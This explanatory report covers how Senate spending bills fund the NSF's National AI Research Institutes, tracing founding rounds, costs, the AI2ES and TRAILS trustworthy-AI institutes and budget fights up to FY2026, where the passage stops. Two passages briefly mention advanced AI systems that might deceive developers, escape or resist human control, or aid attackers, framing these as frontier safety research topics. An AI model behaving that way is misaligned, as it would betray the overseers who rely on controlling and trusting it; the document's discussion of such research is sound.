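# Senate funding of the National Science Foundation's National AI Research Institutes

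## How a Senate spending bill reaches an AI institute

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes are university-led research centers that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and its partners have funded since 2020. NSF is the federal agency for research in science and engineering outside medicine, and a major funder of university research. A typical institute joins several universities with companies or public bodies and has about $20 million to spend over five years. NSF supported 22 institutes in 2025, and the Department of Agriculture has paid for five others.

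The National Science Foundation's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* lists three missions for every institute: add to fundamental knowledge of AI, apply AI to practical problems that matter to the US economy, and train people for AI work. At the AI Institute for Advances in Optimization, one of several led from the Georgia Institute of Technology, researchers combine AI with mathematical optimization and test the results on energy systems, supply chains and circuit design. Its training plans cover high school through graduate study. NSF and the chipmaker Intel share the institute's cost, according to *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024), an annual account of the program by the National Science and Technology Council, a White House body.

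NSF's own share of the institutes' funding comes from the yearly spending bill for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, the science agencies and related agencies (the CJS bill). A subcommittee of the Senate Appropriations Committee drafts the Senate's version. Its bill for fiscal year (FY) 2026, which runs from October 2025 to September 2026, had one large sum for NSF's research and no line for the AI institutes. An institute gets part of such a sum only if NSF chooses to fund it.

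### Authorization and appropriation

Congress normally authorizes programs and funds them in separate laws. An authorization creates or permits a program and may specify a funding ceiling. An appropriation gives an agency the legal authority to commit and pay out money, as Aherne explains in *Appropriations Report Language* (2023), a Congressional Research Service guide.

The National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of that year's defense policy act, authorizes the institutes. NSF had already launched its first institutes by then. Section 5201, now in Title 15 (Commerce and Trade) of the U.S. Code, requires NSF's director to run a program of institutes, but only "subject to the availability of funds appropriated for this purpose." Other agency heads may fund institutes too. Each institute must work either on one sector, such as health or agriculture,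 or on a challenge that cuts across AI, such as trustworthiness. It must also bring public and private organizations together, support research at more than one university, and include education and workforce training.

Congress put no dollar figure in section 5201. It authorized money in section 5401, a broader instruction to NSF to fund AI research and education. The amount was $868 million for FY2021 and rose about 5% a year to $1,055.06 million for FY2025, the last year listed in the U.S. Code.

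The National Science Foundation's (NSF) FY2027 budget request includes a table of current authorizations that lists $1,055.06 million for FY2025 and zero for each of the next two years. Those amounts match the statute, but NSF assigns the whole sum to section 5401(f), a pilot program of quick grants for fast-moving research topics, whereas Congress authorized it for all of section 5401. Under either reading, Congress set none of it aside for the institutes.

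The zeros don't require NSF to stop. Section 5201 doesn't expire, and Congress can appropriate money for a purpose after the authorized sums run out. House and Senate rules require the appropriations committees to list such cases in their reports. A large authorization also doesn't guarantee equally large funding. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in FY2026, but Congress appropriated less than half of that.

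### From the president's request to a single account

The yearly cycle starts with the president's budget request, which includes proposed wording for the law. For FY2026, the White House Office of Management and Budget proposed a single sum that NSF could commit over two years for its main research account, Research and Related Activities (R&RA). NSF sends Congress a longer justification with its plans for particular programs, including AI.

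The House and Senate subcommittees then write their own bills. Members of each chamber can ask their subcommittee for a funding level, or for wording in the bill or its accompanying report. Such a request is the most direct way for a senator to help the AI institutes. The subcommittee may accept, alter or drop a request, and sometimes it moves wording requested for the bill into the report. The full committee can amend the bill and the report before it sends the bill to the Senate.

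Negotiators from the two appropriations committees later agree on a final bill and write an explanatory statement to go with it. Aherne describes this statement as usually the most authoritative source on what Congress intended, but the earlier committee reports still matter. In the statement for the FY2023 agriculture bill, for instance, the negotiators gave the House committee's report the same weight as their own text wherever the two did not conflict. A sentence in a Senate report can therefore still count when the final statement doesn't address the subject.

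Both chambers must pass the final bill and the president must sign it. If that hasn't happened by 1 October, Congress can pass a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that usually keeps agencies at the previous year's funding level. It used one for all of FY2025. These laws typically come without an accompanying report, so agencies get less new instruction.

The bill funds NSF by account. NSF has six accounts, and one of them, Research and Related Activities (R&RA), made up about four-fifths of its FY2025 appropriation. Neither the House nor the Senate committee's FY2026 bill divided R&RA among NSF's research directorates, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). The final FY2026 bill used the Senate's figure for R&RA, according to *FY 2026 Final CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026) from COSSA, an association of social science societies.

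### The legal force of report language

The bill contains little detail, so senators put most of their wishes for NSF into the committee report. There, the committee repeatedly "provides" a sum, "directs" NSF to act, sets a funding floor by providing "not less than" some amount, or "encourages" NSF to do something.

None of the four legally binds an agency if it appears only in a report. The leading example is *B-163922.42* (1975), a decision by GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress. The Senate committee had directed the Department of Labor to give at least $15 million of a $2.4 billion lump sum to a network of job-training centers. Senator Richard Schweiker asked whether the department had to comply. GAO answered that it did not, because Congress had left the instruction out of the act. An agency may divide a lump sum among the permitted purposes in any amounts it likes. GAO applied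 the same rule to a Navy shipbuilding allocation in *Newport News Shipbuilding and Dry Dock Company* (1976). In *B-227033, B-227034* (1987), it treated a lump sum without statutory limits as a sign that Congress intended no binding restrictions.

GAO still assumed in 1975 that agencies would generally follow such instructions in practice, to stay on good terms with Congress and to avoid stricter laws later. If agencies do follow them, the choice of verb matters, as these examples from the Senate Appropriations Committee's FY2026 report show.

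| Phrase in the report | Example for NSF | What the committee expects in practice |
|---|---|---|
| "provides" | $30 million for a pilot that gives researchers access to AI computing | NSF spends that sum on that purpose |
| "not less than" | $49 million for the gravitational-wave observatory LIGO | NSF may spend more, but not less |
| "directs" | Continued support for the mathematical sciences institutes | NSF does it, and chooses the amount where the committee names none |
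| "encourages" | Research on making AI systems easier to explain | NSF considers it and may decline |

Congress can make these expectations legally binding on NSF by copying an instruction into the act, or by declaring in the act that a passage of the report has the force of law. The committees can also press agencies to comply by threatening such steps. In its FY2021 CJS report, the House committee warned that if agencies ignored its wishes, it might write program limits into law and remove their freedom to move funds. It is less certain how often agencies comply. Aherne knew of no systematic review, only a study finding that the Food and Drug Administration had followed most of the directives it received, and older anecdotal evidence of similar compliance.

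### NSF's choices inside the account

After the president signs the act, NSF draws up a spending plan that splits R&RA among its directorates, which cover computing, engineering, biology and other fields. The AI institutes don't get their own share. Almost all the directorates contribute to them, as do outside partners. The directorates also have to pay for ordinary research grants in their own fields.

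The Senate gives a program in this position only weak protection, even when it supports the program. The committee's FY2026 report includes $50 million for quantum research centers and the instruction on the mathematics institutes, but its R&RA pages do not mention the AI institutes. They set only a general floor for AI research, at the FY2024 level. NSF could meet that floor and still shift money from the institutes to small grants or robotics.

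NSF's AI totals suggest how much discretion it has over its spending. Figures from the Congressional Research Service imply that NSF planned to spend about $636 million on AI in FY2024. Its FY2025 plan had $965.18 million, about 50% more, even though Congress had held R&RA flat under the full-year continuing resolution. The Senate did not have to vote for that increase. Some of it may come from how NSF counts, since NSF warns that its AI figure can overlap with other topics.

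Under section 5201, the funding agency must hold a peer-reviewed competition for the awards, so senators don't choose the winners. Outside experts from the public and private sectors judge the proposals. The agency must also make sure that a new institute doesn't needlessly duplicate an existing one. A first award lasts five years, and an institute can apply for five more, which are also awarded on merit.

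Congress appropriates money yearly, so a five-year award depends on several spending bills. NSF pays in yearly installments, which need not be equal. The National Science and Technology Council lists annual amounts only for the institutes that the Department of Agriculture funds, but these show how installments can vary. The institute at Washington State University received $8 million in FY2023 and was due $4 million in FY2024, and the FY2025 request included nothing for it. Each new institute therefore leaves NSF less freedom in how it spends later budgets. If Congress cuts R&RA halfway through an award, NSF has to pay the next installment from a smaller account or reduce the installment.

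### What the institutes cost

The bill does not list the program's yearly cost, but a rough estimate is possible. An award of $20 million over five years comes to $4 million a year. A recent round is consistent with that figure. In AI Institutes' *NSF Invests $100M in 5 National AI Research Institutes and NSF AIVO*, the program's coordinating body reported $100 million from NSF, Capital One and Intel for five institutes and a shared hub. At $4 million each, 22 institutes would cost about $88 million a year. This estimated cost equals about 1.2% of an R&RA account of $7,176.5 million and about 9% of the $965.18 million that NSF planned for AI in FY2025.

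Federal spending records show a somewhat lower cost. The National Science and Technology Council counted $118.5 million for the institutes in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, and projected $72.3 million for 2025. Without the five agricultural institutes, the totals are about $79 million, $61 million and $68 million. These totals cover 20 institutes and exclude the two for astronomy that NSF later added with the Simons Foundation. At the estimated $4 million each, 20 institutes would cost $80 million a year, which is close to the 2023 total but too high for 2024 and 2025.

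Partner money makes NSF's share smaller still. NSF estimated that its 22 institutes had $41 million in support from other sources for 2025. If the $88 million includes all of that, NSF would be paying about $47 million, or 0.7% of R&RA. Some of the partner money probably comes on top of the awards, so $47 million is the low end.

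## The first 25 institutes, 2020 to 2023

NSF launched the program in October 2019 with the Departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and Transportation, according to Gibson's *New NSF AI Research Institutes to push forward the frontiers*, an article that NSF published with the first awards. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* (2025) gives two start dates, FY2019 in its chapter on AI and 2020 in its chapter on research centers. October 2019 fell in FY2020, so "FY2019" is probably a mistake for calendar year 2019, unless NSF was counting preparatory work.

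Congress did not require the program by law until 15 months after its launch, but it controlled the size of NSF's Research and Related Activities (R&RA) account. For FY2020, the president asked Congress to cut R&RA by about 13%, from $6,504.51 million to $5,662.96 million. Congress instead raised it by about 3%, excluding pandemic aid, according to NSF figures. The increase of about $215 million was roughly ten times the yearly cost of the five institutes NSF funded that year.

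### Seven institutes in 2020

NSF's *FY 2021 Budget Request to Congress* described plans to fund up to six institutes in FY2020, with up to $20 million each over five years. It listed six subjects: the foundations of machine learning, trustworthy AI, agriculture and food, education, making molecules and materials, and discovery in physics. NSF funded five institutes, one on each subject except agriculture and food, for which the Department of Agriculture funded two. The seven awards totaled $140 million, according to NSF's *Expanding the geography of innovation* (2021).

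The University of Texas at Austin leads the institute on foundations. Its researchers look for algorithms that handle changing data. They also want to explain why deep learning, the method behind most current AI, works in cases where conventional statistics suggests it should fail. At the University of Colorado Boulder, researchers are developing classroom software that tracks students' speech, gestures and gaze to help them learn in groups. The institute at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign combines machine learning with automated chemistry so that people without a chemist's training can design new molecules. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology build principles of physics into AI methods. They hope this will help scientists choose which data to analyze from experiments that produce too much, such as those at the Large Hadron Collider. The University of Oklahoma's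 institute works on trustworthy AI for weather forecasting.

The other partner agencies' contributions are less clear. Digital Watch's *US National Science Foundation establishes new AI institutes* names the Federal Highway Administration and the Department of Homeland Security's research arm as partners in the round. NSF's plan had also mentioned the Department of Veterans Affairs. But the National Science and Technology Council credits the five institutes to NSF alone. The other agencies may have helped plan the program or judge proposals without paying for an institute.

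### Eleven institutes in 2021

When NSF announced the 2020 awards, it expected the next round to provide $160 million for around eight institutes, Gibson wrote. The round grew to 11 institutes and $220 million. The average stayed at $20 million per institute, so the extra $60 million paid for three more institutes rather than larger ones.

Outside funders joined NSF in seven of the 11 awards. The Department of Homeland Security shared the cost of three, all concerned with networks or the control of complex systems:

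- Ohio State University's institute designs wireless networks that can repair and adjust themselves.
- Duke University's works on edge computing, which means processing data on or near a user's device instead of in a distant data center.
- The University of Washington's develops AI that can safely control complex physical systems in real time.

Companies helped pay for the other four. Intel supported two institutes on mathematical optimization, the one at the Georgia Institute of Technology and another at the University of California San Diego, whose subjects include chip design. Amazon and Google backed another Georgia Tech institute, for AI that helps older adults live independently and helps their caregivers work together. The consulting firm Accenture backed one in Georgia for adult online education. Most of these subjects are close to the funder's business. The council does not list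 each partner's share, so it is hard to tell how much NSF saved.

NSF funded two institutes by itself. North Carolina State University leads one that teaches science through interactive stories with AI characters. Ohio State leads the other, which builds computing infrastructure that non-specialist scientists can use for AI. The Department of Agriculture paid for the last two of the 11.

### Seven institutes in 2023

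NSF made no awards for new institutes in 2022. It published the call for the next round in October 2021, with full proposals due in May 2022. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2021) lists five federal partners in that call and one company, IBM. The federal partners were the Departments of Agriculture, Defense, Education and Homeland Security, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce.

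The result was $140 million for seven institutes in 2023, NSF announced. They covered six themes:

| Theme | Lead university | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | Maryland | NSF, NIST |
| Cybersecurity | California, Santa Barbara | NSF, Homeland Security, IBM |
| Climate-smart agriculture and forestry | Minnesota | Agriculture |
| AI and the brain | Columbia | NSF, Defense |
| Decision making | Carnegie Mellon | NSF |
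| Education | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | NSF, Education |
| Education | Buffalo | NSF, Education |

The Santa Barbara researchers are designing AI agents that work with security staff to anticipate and counter attacks on computer networks. The Columbia institute brings neuroscientists and AI researchers together. The Carnegie Mellon institute aims to help emergency managers and public health officials decide quickly when information and resources are short. The Illinois institute develops tools that encourage children to persist and cooperate. The Buffalo institute is working on a system to analyze classroom video and audio to find children who need help with speech or language.

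In its FY2023 budget request, NSF planned to fund up to seven new institutes itself, besides any that the Department of Agriculture funded, but it funded six. Including the Minnesota institute, the three rounds created 25 institutes, with announced funding of $500 million. NSF was the only federal or private funder of eight of them and shared the cost of 12.

NSF and its partners had wide control over what these institutes study, because each call for proposals lists themes and applicants must respond to one. An agency that contributes money can apparently get an institute in its own field. Among the 2023 institutes, for example, the Department of Education helped fund both education institutes, and Homeland Security helped fund the one on cybersecurity.

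Joint funding also spreads responsibility across Senate subcommittees. NIST's share of the Maryland institute comes from the CJS bill because that bill funds the Department of Commerce. The contributions from Homeland Security, Defense and Education come from bills that other subcommittees draft. The CJS subcommittee could therefore cut NSF's budget without reducing those contributions, although probably few of the jointly funded institutes could continue on the partners' money alone.

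### The agricultural institutes

The annual agriculture spending bill funds the Department of Agriculture's five institutes, so the CJS subcommittee doesn't control that money. The department pays it out through its research funding arm, the National Institute of Food and Agriculture.

| Launched | Lead university | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | California, Davis | Crop breeding, food processing and nutrition |
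| 2020 | Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Farm robotics, livestock and soil health |
| 2021 | Washington State | Labor, water and weather problems on farms |
| 2021 | Iowa State | Digital models of plants, for breeding and growing crops |
| 2023 | Minnesota | Carbon accounting on farms and in forests |

The department's yearly total varies because its installments are uneven, so a fall in the total is weak evidence that its support has weakened. The amounts listed by the National Science and Technology Council add up to $40 million for FY2023, $8 million in the plan for FY2024 and $4 million in the request for FY2025. The payments to Minnesota of $8 million, nothing and $4 million would make sense if the department paid for the first two years up front.

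### What Congress appropriated and NSF spent

The table shows NSF's total appropriation and its spending on AI and on the institutes, in millions of dollars. The figures come from several NSF budget requests, except for one from the Computing Research Association's analysis *NSF FY2022 Request* (2021). A dash marks a missing figure.

| Fiscal year | NSF appropriation | AI | AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|
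| 2020 | 8,354.33 | – | – |
| 2021 | 9,086.76 | 701.78 (actual) | 62.70 (actual) |
| 2022 | 8,863.00 | – | 69 (request) |
| 2023 | 9,876.51 | 734.41 (request) | 70.31 (request) |
| 2024 | 9,060.00 | 635.65 (plan) | 52.28 (plan) |
| 2025 | 8,826.00 | 965.18 (plan) | – |
| 2026 | 8,750.00 | 655.23 (request) | 40.88 (request) |

The appropriations include extra money from special laws: $76 million in FY2020 and $600 million in FY2021 for the pandemic, $25 million in FY2022 after a hurricane, and about $1,038 million in FY2023 from a disaster relief act. The AI figures for FY2021 and FY2023 come from NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its FY2023 budget request.

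FY2021 is the only year in the table with actual spending figures. The institutes received about 9% of NSF's AI spending and 0.7% of its appropriation that year. In mid-2021, NSF planned to spend $51 million on them, half of it from its computing directorate, according to CRA. It ended up spending $62.70 million, 23% more than planned. That is an average of about $4.5 million for each of the 14 institutes it was funding, although NSF says the usual maximum is $4 million a year. It may have paid some installments early.

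The FY2022 and FY2023 requests are less reliable guides to spending because Congress gave NSF about 13% less than the president requested in FY2022 and 6% less in FY2023, even with the extra money. NSF may have cut its plans for the institutes, or kept them and cut something else. The FY2024 plan is better evidence, since NSF made it after Congress had set the budget. Its $52.28 million for 22 institutes is near the low end of the earlier estimate of $47 million to $88 million a year.

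The number of institutes funded in each round doesn't closely follow NSF's appropriation. Congress gave NSF more than the president requested in FY2020 and FY2021, even without the pandemic money. NSF and its partners funded seven institutes in FY2020 and 11 in FY2021. In FY2023, NSF had its largest appropriation in the table, but the round shrank to seven institutes. The number of partners and NSF's existing commitments may have mattered more than the total appropriation.

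These totals are weak evidence of the Senate's own position, because both chambers agreed on them and the Senate may have wanted more or less. Still, Congress had to keep R&RA large enough for NSF to add institutes without deep cuts elsewhere, and in FY2020 it did so against the president's request.

### The size of the network and the differing counts

By 2025 NSF's institutes involved 334 academic institutions, up from the 326 NSF had counted in 2024. They also had 521 other partners, including companies, states and federal agencies, down from 547. Outside support was $41 million in both years.

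The count of institutions may overstate the network's reach. NSF does not say whether it counts a university once or once per institute, and many universities belong to several. The University of Washington, for example, leads one of the first 25 institutes and takes part in seven more. Leadership is somewhat concentrated. Georgia Tech and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign each lead three of the 25, according to NSF's and the council's lists, and Ohio State leads two. NSF does not estimate how many people take part, because it has no accurate way to count them across such large and complex institutes.

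Official counts of the institutes also differ. The council's report for FY2025 lists the 25 from the three founding rounds. NSF's list of 22 for that year leaves out the five agricultural institutes and adds the two astronomy institutes from FY2024. Together, the two lists include 27 institutes.

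## The institutes for trustworthy AI

"Trustworthy AI" is the program's label for research on making AI systems reliable, explainable and fair, and on when people are right to trust them. NSF used it as a theme in both the 2020 and 2023 rounds and funded one institute on it each time. The first, known as AI2ES, works on AI for weather, climate and coastal oceanography. The second, TRAILS, works on AI in law and society. Their awards come to about $40 million, or 8% of the $500 million announced for the first 25 institutes. The National Science and Technology Council lists these members and funders:

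| | AI2ES | TRAILS |
|---|---|---|
| Lead university | Oklahoma | Maryland |
| Other universities and colleges | Albany, Central Michigan, Colorado State, Del Mar College, North Carolina State, Texas A&M-Corpus Christi, Washington | Cornell, George Washington, Morgan State |
| Other member | University Corporation for Atmospheric Research | – |
| Funders | NSF | NSF, NIST |

### What the label covers

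The label "trustworthy" refers partly to the AI system itself. When TRAILS began, NIST planned to help it develop ways to measure and certify eight properties: safety, fairness, privacy, transparency, explainability, accountability, accuracy and reliability, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Leads New $20M NSF Institute for Trustworthy AI* (2023). The council's description of AI2ES treats trustworthiness as little more than accuracy and reliability.

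The rest concerns the people who use the system. Hal Daumé III, the director of TRAILS, argues that people often "overtrust" AI with tasks it can't do and "undertrust" systems that could help them. The aim is for people to trust a system as much as its reliability warrants. Forecasters benefit little from an accurate storm model if they ignore it, and relying on an inaccurate one increases the harm it does.

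Research on the safety of the most advanced models focuses instead mainly on general-purpose systems that might deceive their developers, escape human control or help someone carry out a serious attack. The two fields share some methods, such as interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and testing whether a model still works on unusual or hostile inputs. But a technique that explains a storm forecast may not work on a large language model that can plan and write code, and AI2ES had little reason to test its weather models for deception.

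### AI2ES, the weather institute

Amy McGovern, a professor of engineering and meteorology, applied for the award in January 2020 and learned in May that she had won it, according to the University of Oklahoma's *Trustworthy research and technology key to artificial intelligence institutes success*. The award was worth about $20 million over five years.

According to the award abstract on the grants database Grantome, researchers would build physical constraints into machine-learning models, find ways to interpret models of data that vary across space and time, estimate the uncertainty of predictions, and make models robust to adversarial data, meaning inputs that could cause errors. The models would predict dangerous weather and ocean events from hours to months ahead. Social scientists would study how risk communication affects experts' trust in AI and their willingness to use it.

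One study in NSF's list of the institute's papers surveyed forecasters from the 2021 Hazardous Weather Testbed about machine-learning products. The testbed lets forecasters try new tools, so the respondents were people who might use the products. A survey can show what forecasters think of a tool, but they may use it differently than their answers suggest when a storm is approaching.

The institute also trained students. Texas A&M-Corpus Christi alone used the money to support about 50 undergraduate and graduate students, who gave more than 100 presentations as first authors, according to FedScoop's *An AI weather lab lost NSF funding*. Ten of the students came from a community college.

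In 2025 NSF decided not to renew the award. Riddle (2025), in *The federal government ends funding for an ambitious AI project*, reported the decision for NPR as one of the Trump administration's cuts. NSF let the award run its full five years, then allowed a "no-cost extension", which gave the institute another year to spend the rest of the original grant but no new money. McGovern told FedScoop that the decision "destroys AI2ES", because smaller grants to one or two researchers can't sustain a collaboration among seven universities.

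That extra year should have run out by about the autumn of 2026. In *NSF Renewed Two AI Institutes and Let a Third Die* (6 September 2026), the grant-writing company Granted described the institute as still spending its remaining money and reported that NSF had no competition open for new institutes. So AI2ES has no renewal and no obvious way to apply again, and in late 2026 it has at most some money left from its first award.

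NSF gave no public reason. A spokesperson praised the early institutes and said more awards were possible, "subject to appropriations". A shortage of money is a weak explanation by itself, because Congress had held R&RA flat for FY2025 and a second award of the same size would have cost about $4 million a year, or 0.06% of the account. NSF also renewed other institutes from the 2020 round. IAIFI, the physics institute at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received five more years of funding after publishing over 300 peer-reviewed papers. NSF renewed the machine-learning institute in Texas too, according to UT Austin's *UT Expands Research on AI to Support Breakthroughs in Science*.

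Politics may have played a part. The administration had restricted NSF grants related to diversity and environmental justice and proposed closing the research office of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and ocean agency. AI2ES had "climate" in its name and promised in its abstract to bring in underrepresented students. But this evidence is circumstantial, and the peer reviewers who assess renewals may have preferred other proposals.

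The Senate did not make this decision, although Congress knew about the institute. NSF's *AI Institutes Hill Day Booklet* (2023), written for an event on Capitol Hill, has a section on it. In the week of FedScoop's article, Senator Tammy Baldwin asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, how the government could expand its use of AI in forecasting.

*Senate Report 119-44*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's report on the FY2026 bill, even includes a passage on VORTEX-SE, a study of tornadoes in the southeastern United States that NSF runs with NOAA. The committee "expects" future budget requests to include adequate money for it. A similar sentence about AI2ES would not have bound NSF, but it would have made the decision more awkward.

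### TRAILS, the law and society institute

TRAILS is still funded. Its award runs from June 2023 to May 2028, according to HigherGov's *Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS)*, a copy of the federal award record. NSF first committed $2.25 million and had raised the total to $17.19 million by September 2025, less than halfway through the five years. That is 86% of the $20 million, so at most about $2.8 million depended on later spending bills. TRAILS is therefore much less exposed to a budget cut than an institute funded in equal yearly installments. The record lists $7.63 million from R&RA and no source for the rest, so NIST's share is unclear.

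The institute has four lines of research:

- **Participation:** how to involve the people whom an AI system affects in its design.
- **Technical design:** algorithms that are more transparent and robust, and that reflect those people's values.
- **Perception:** how people make sense of AI systems, and how to measure whether an explanation helps them.
- **Governance:** which rules for data and AI support trust, and how technical choices affect them.

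TRAILS uses some of its money for small "seed" grants to new projects. It announced seven in July 2025, worth just over $750,000 in total, and five more in August 2026, worth just over $515,000. In March 2026 it made 11 awards of up to $25,000 each for work with communities, according to George Washington University's *TRAILS Announces Broader Impact Awards to Empower Trustworthy AI Leaders* (2026).

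The August 2026 projects in TRAILS's announcement are still only plans. David Broniatowski of George Washington University and Valerie Reyna of Cornell will use reports from the AI Incident Database, a collection of AI failures, to study why people react differently to the same failure. They want to know whether an explanation that fits a person's worldview restores trust better than detailed technical information does. If it does, the finding could be put to good use, but a company could also use it to restore trust in a product it hadn't fixed.

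Another team will build small AI systems to help drones make safer predictions in cities, and will test the systems in simulations with changing light and unexpected obstacles. A third team will do case studies of how local governments in Maryland and Washington, D.C., turn general principles about AI into everyday practice.

The institute now describes its purpose differently. In 2023 it wanted ethics, human rights and the views of marginalized communities to drive AI. Its announcement of the 2025 grants, TRAILS (2025), still mentions human rights but adds "tech innovation and competitiveness". The new wording is closer to the second Trump administration's priorities. The research seems to have changed less, since the 2026 projects still include participatory design and governance.

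TRAILS will face the same decision as AI2ES. According to Granted, an institute must apply for renewal by the end of October in its fifth year, which would be October 2027 for TRAILS. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland welcomed the original award and said it would help limit the risks of AI. His support may help the institute politically, but outside reviewers will judge the application.

### Whether this is AI safety funding

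Biden administration officials presented the institutes partly as a response to AI's dangers. In its 2023 announcement, NSF said that the new institutes would help address "the risks and potential harms posed by AI". Arati Prabhakar, then the White House science adviser, said that the network would promote innovation that "safeguards people's safety and rights". Laurie Locascio, then the director of NIST, said that the ability to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy was limited and that TRAILS could improve it.

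The law partly supports this view. According to the National Science and Technology Council, the National AI Initiative Act requires institutes to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI research. There is also a practical argument for it, since regulators and companies need ways to test any AI system and explain its outputs, and people trained at these institutes can later work on more advanced models.

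The other view rests mostly on what the institutes do. When NSF declined to renew AI2ES, McGovern spoke about collaboration and training, and Philippe Tissot, who helps lead the institute from Corpus Christi, spoke about competition with other countries. Neither defended it as AI safety research. Alan Gerard, a retired NOAA meteorologist, worried about the supply of new scientists. He also valued the institute's work on AI forecasts that people would understand and trust, but the danger in that case is failing to predict a tornado, and the AI is only a tool for making the prediction.

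TRAILS is a closer case. The two areas of application in its award abstract are systems that spread information, such as social media, and energy-intensive systems, such as autonomous ones. Its work on governance and on measuring trust could apply to advanced models, but none of the five projects from August 2026 tests whether a model deceives people, resists human control or could help an attacker.

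Most of the $40 million plausibly counts as AI safety funding if AI safety means preventing harm from any AI system. If it means preventing catastrophic harm from the most advanced models, only part of the TRAILS money and very little of the AI2ES money counts, so including the full $40 million would overstate federal spending on that research.

The label also misses relevant work elsewhere in the program. The Texas institute on machine learning looks for theories that could make algorithms reliable enough for safety-critical uses. In its second phase, the MIT institute will use ideas from physics to understand AI systems themselves, according to Granted. This work may be more useful for understanding advanced models than anything AI2ES did, although NSF funded it as physics research.

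### What Congress asked for directly

Congress has also considered asking NSF for this kind of research outside the institutes. In July 2023, the House CJS subcommittee approved a FY2024 bill whose accompanying materials provided "up to $20 million" for NSF research on AI explainability. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, compared the two chambers' proposals and found no matching sum in the Senate's. The Senate committee only encouraged NSF to fund research on AI transparency.

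The House was more specific than the Senate on explainability at NSF, which was unusual. Across all the FY2024 spending bills, the federation counted 65 AI provisions in the Senate and 44 in the House, and concluded that the Senate tended to prescribe AI funding while the House left agencies more discretion.

The House amount of "up to" $20 million was large by the program's standards. Spent in one year, it would cover the yearly cost of five institutes. But the wording set no minimum, so NSF could have spent far less and still complied. The federation's comparison covers the provision only through the subcommittee stage. Even if negotiators kept it in the final FY2024 agreement, it did not guarantee any new research.

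Two years later the Senate committee returned to the subject in its FY2026 report, which encourages NSF to fund "meritorious research" on the transparency, interpretability and explainability of AI, to better understand why models produce the outputs they do. This is closer to research on advanced models than most of what AI2ES did. But the committee specified no amount, and NSF is free to decline because the report only encourages the funding. NSF could also cite work it already funds, including the technical research at TRAILS.

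The committee suggested using the section 5401 pilot of quick grants for this research, although that section's authorized amounts ended with FY2025. The committee's encouragement still applies under the final FY2026 bill unless the final explanatory statement contradicted it, but it did not create a program or give NSF money for the research.

The same Senate report encourages NSF to support research on practical guidelines for deploying AI in organizations. TRAILS already studies nearly the same topic in local governments, but the committee directed the suggestion to NSF's social science directorate and did not mention the institute.

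Appropriators sometimes name the institutes. According to the Federation of American Scientists, both chambers encouraged the Department of Agriculture's research arm to support the institutes in their FY2024 reports on the agriculture bill. The federation's list for the CJS bill has no such entry for NSF.

By 2026 some of the interest in explainability had moved to NIST. In June the House Science Committee took up H.R. 9363, a bill on NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates AI models. The committee approved by voice vote an amendment from Representative Valerie Foushee that added research on explainability and interpretability. If the bill became law, the research would still need an appropriation.

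## Flat budgets and proposed cuts, fiscal years 2024 to 2027

Congress gave NSF's Research and Related Activities (R&RA) account $7,176.5 million in each of FY2024, FY2025 and FY2026. Over those three years the president's request for the whole agency fell from $11.3 billion to $3.9 billion. The table shows the request, each chamber's bill and the result for NSF as a whole, in billions of dollars.

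| Fiscal year | Request | House bill | Senate bill | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 11.3 | 9.6 | 9.50 | 9.06 |
| 2025 | 10.2 | 9.3 | 9.55 | 8.83 |
| 2026 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 9.00 | 8.75 |
| 2027 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 8.83 | Not settled |

President Biden requested more NSF funding for FY2024 and FY2025 than either chamber of Congress would provide. President Trump requested less than half of NSF's existing budget for FY2026 and again for FY2027, and in those years the Senate's figure was higher than both his and the House's.

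### FY2024 and FY2025

The final FY2024 act gave NSF about $440 million less than the Senate bill and 20% less than the president's request. Spending caps that Congress had agreed to in 2023 left little room for research. NSF took much of the cut from its newest directorate, Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which tries to turn research into products. In *IMHO* (2026), Joel Widder, a longtime advocate for NSF, writes that TIP's budget fell from roughly $880 million to $618 million.

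For FY2025, the Senate committee proposed giving NSF about $490 million more than it had received in FY2024. Congress instead passed a full-year continuing resolution in March 2025, so neither the increase nor the committee's new instructions took effect.

NSF did not receive all of the flat budget. Congress provided $9,060 million, but NSF counts only $8,826 million. The $234 million difference equals the whole appropriation for building major research facilities, which Congress had labeled emergency spending and Trump declined to release. The institutes lost nothing directly, because their money comes from the Research and Related Activities (R&RA) account.

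### New institutes in 2024 and 2025

NSF kept adding institutes in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 it added two astronomy institutes in partnership with the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science. A $100 million round with Capital One and Intel followed on 29 July 2025, according to AI Institutes. NSF listed the round's subjects as mental health, materials discovery, science and mathematics education, collaboration between people and AI, and drug development.

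Some of the five awards in that round went to existing institutes. NSF AIVO, the hub that the round also funded, counts 29 institutes funded since the program began. The founding rounds created 25 and the astronomy awards added two, so only two of the 2025 awards could have created new institutes, and the other three were probably renewals. The subjects are consistent with this, since education and drug development match the institutes that NSF first funded in 2020 at Colorado and Illinois, while no earlier institute specialized in mental health.

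The total of 29 includes every institute ever funded, including AI2ES, the weather institute that NSF decided not to renew. Some of the 29 may be closing.

Congress had little to do with the 2025 round. It gave NSF few new instructions that year, and NSF linked the round to the White House's AI Action Plan. At the time, the White House was also asking Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half.

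### The FY2026 request and the Senate's answer

The FY2026 request would have cut NSF's budget by 57% but largely spared AI. NSF requested about 3% more for AI research than it had planned for FY2024, but 22% less for the AI institutes.

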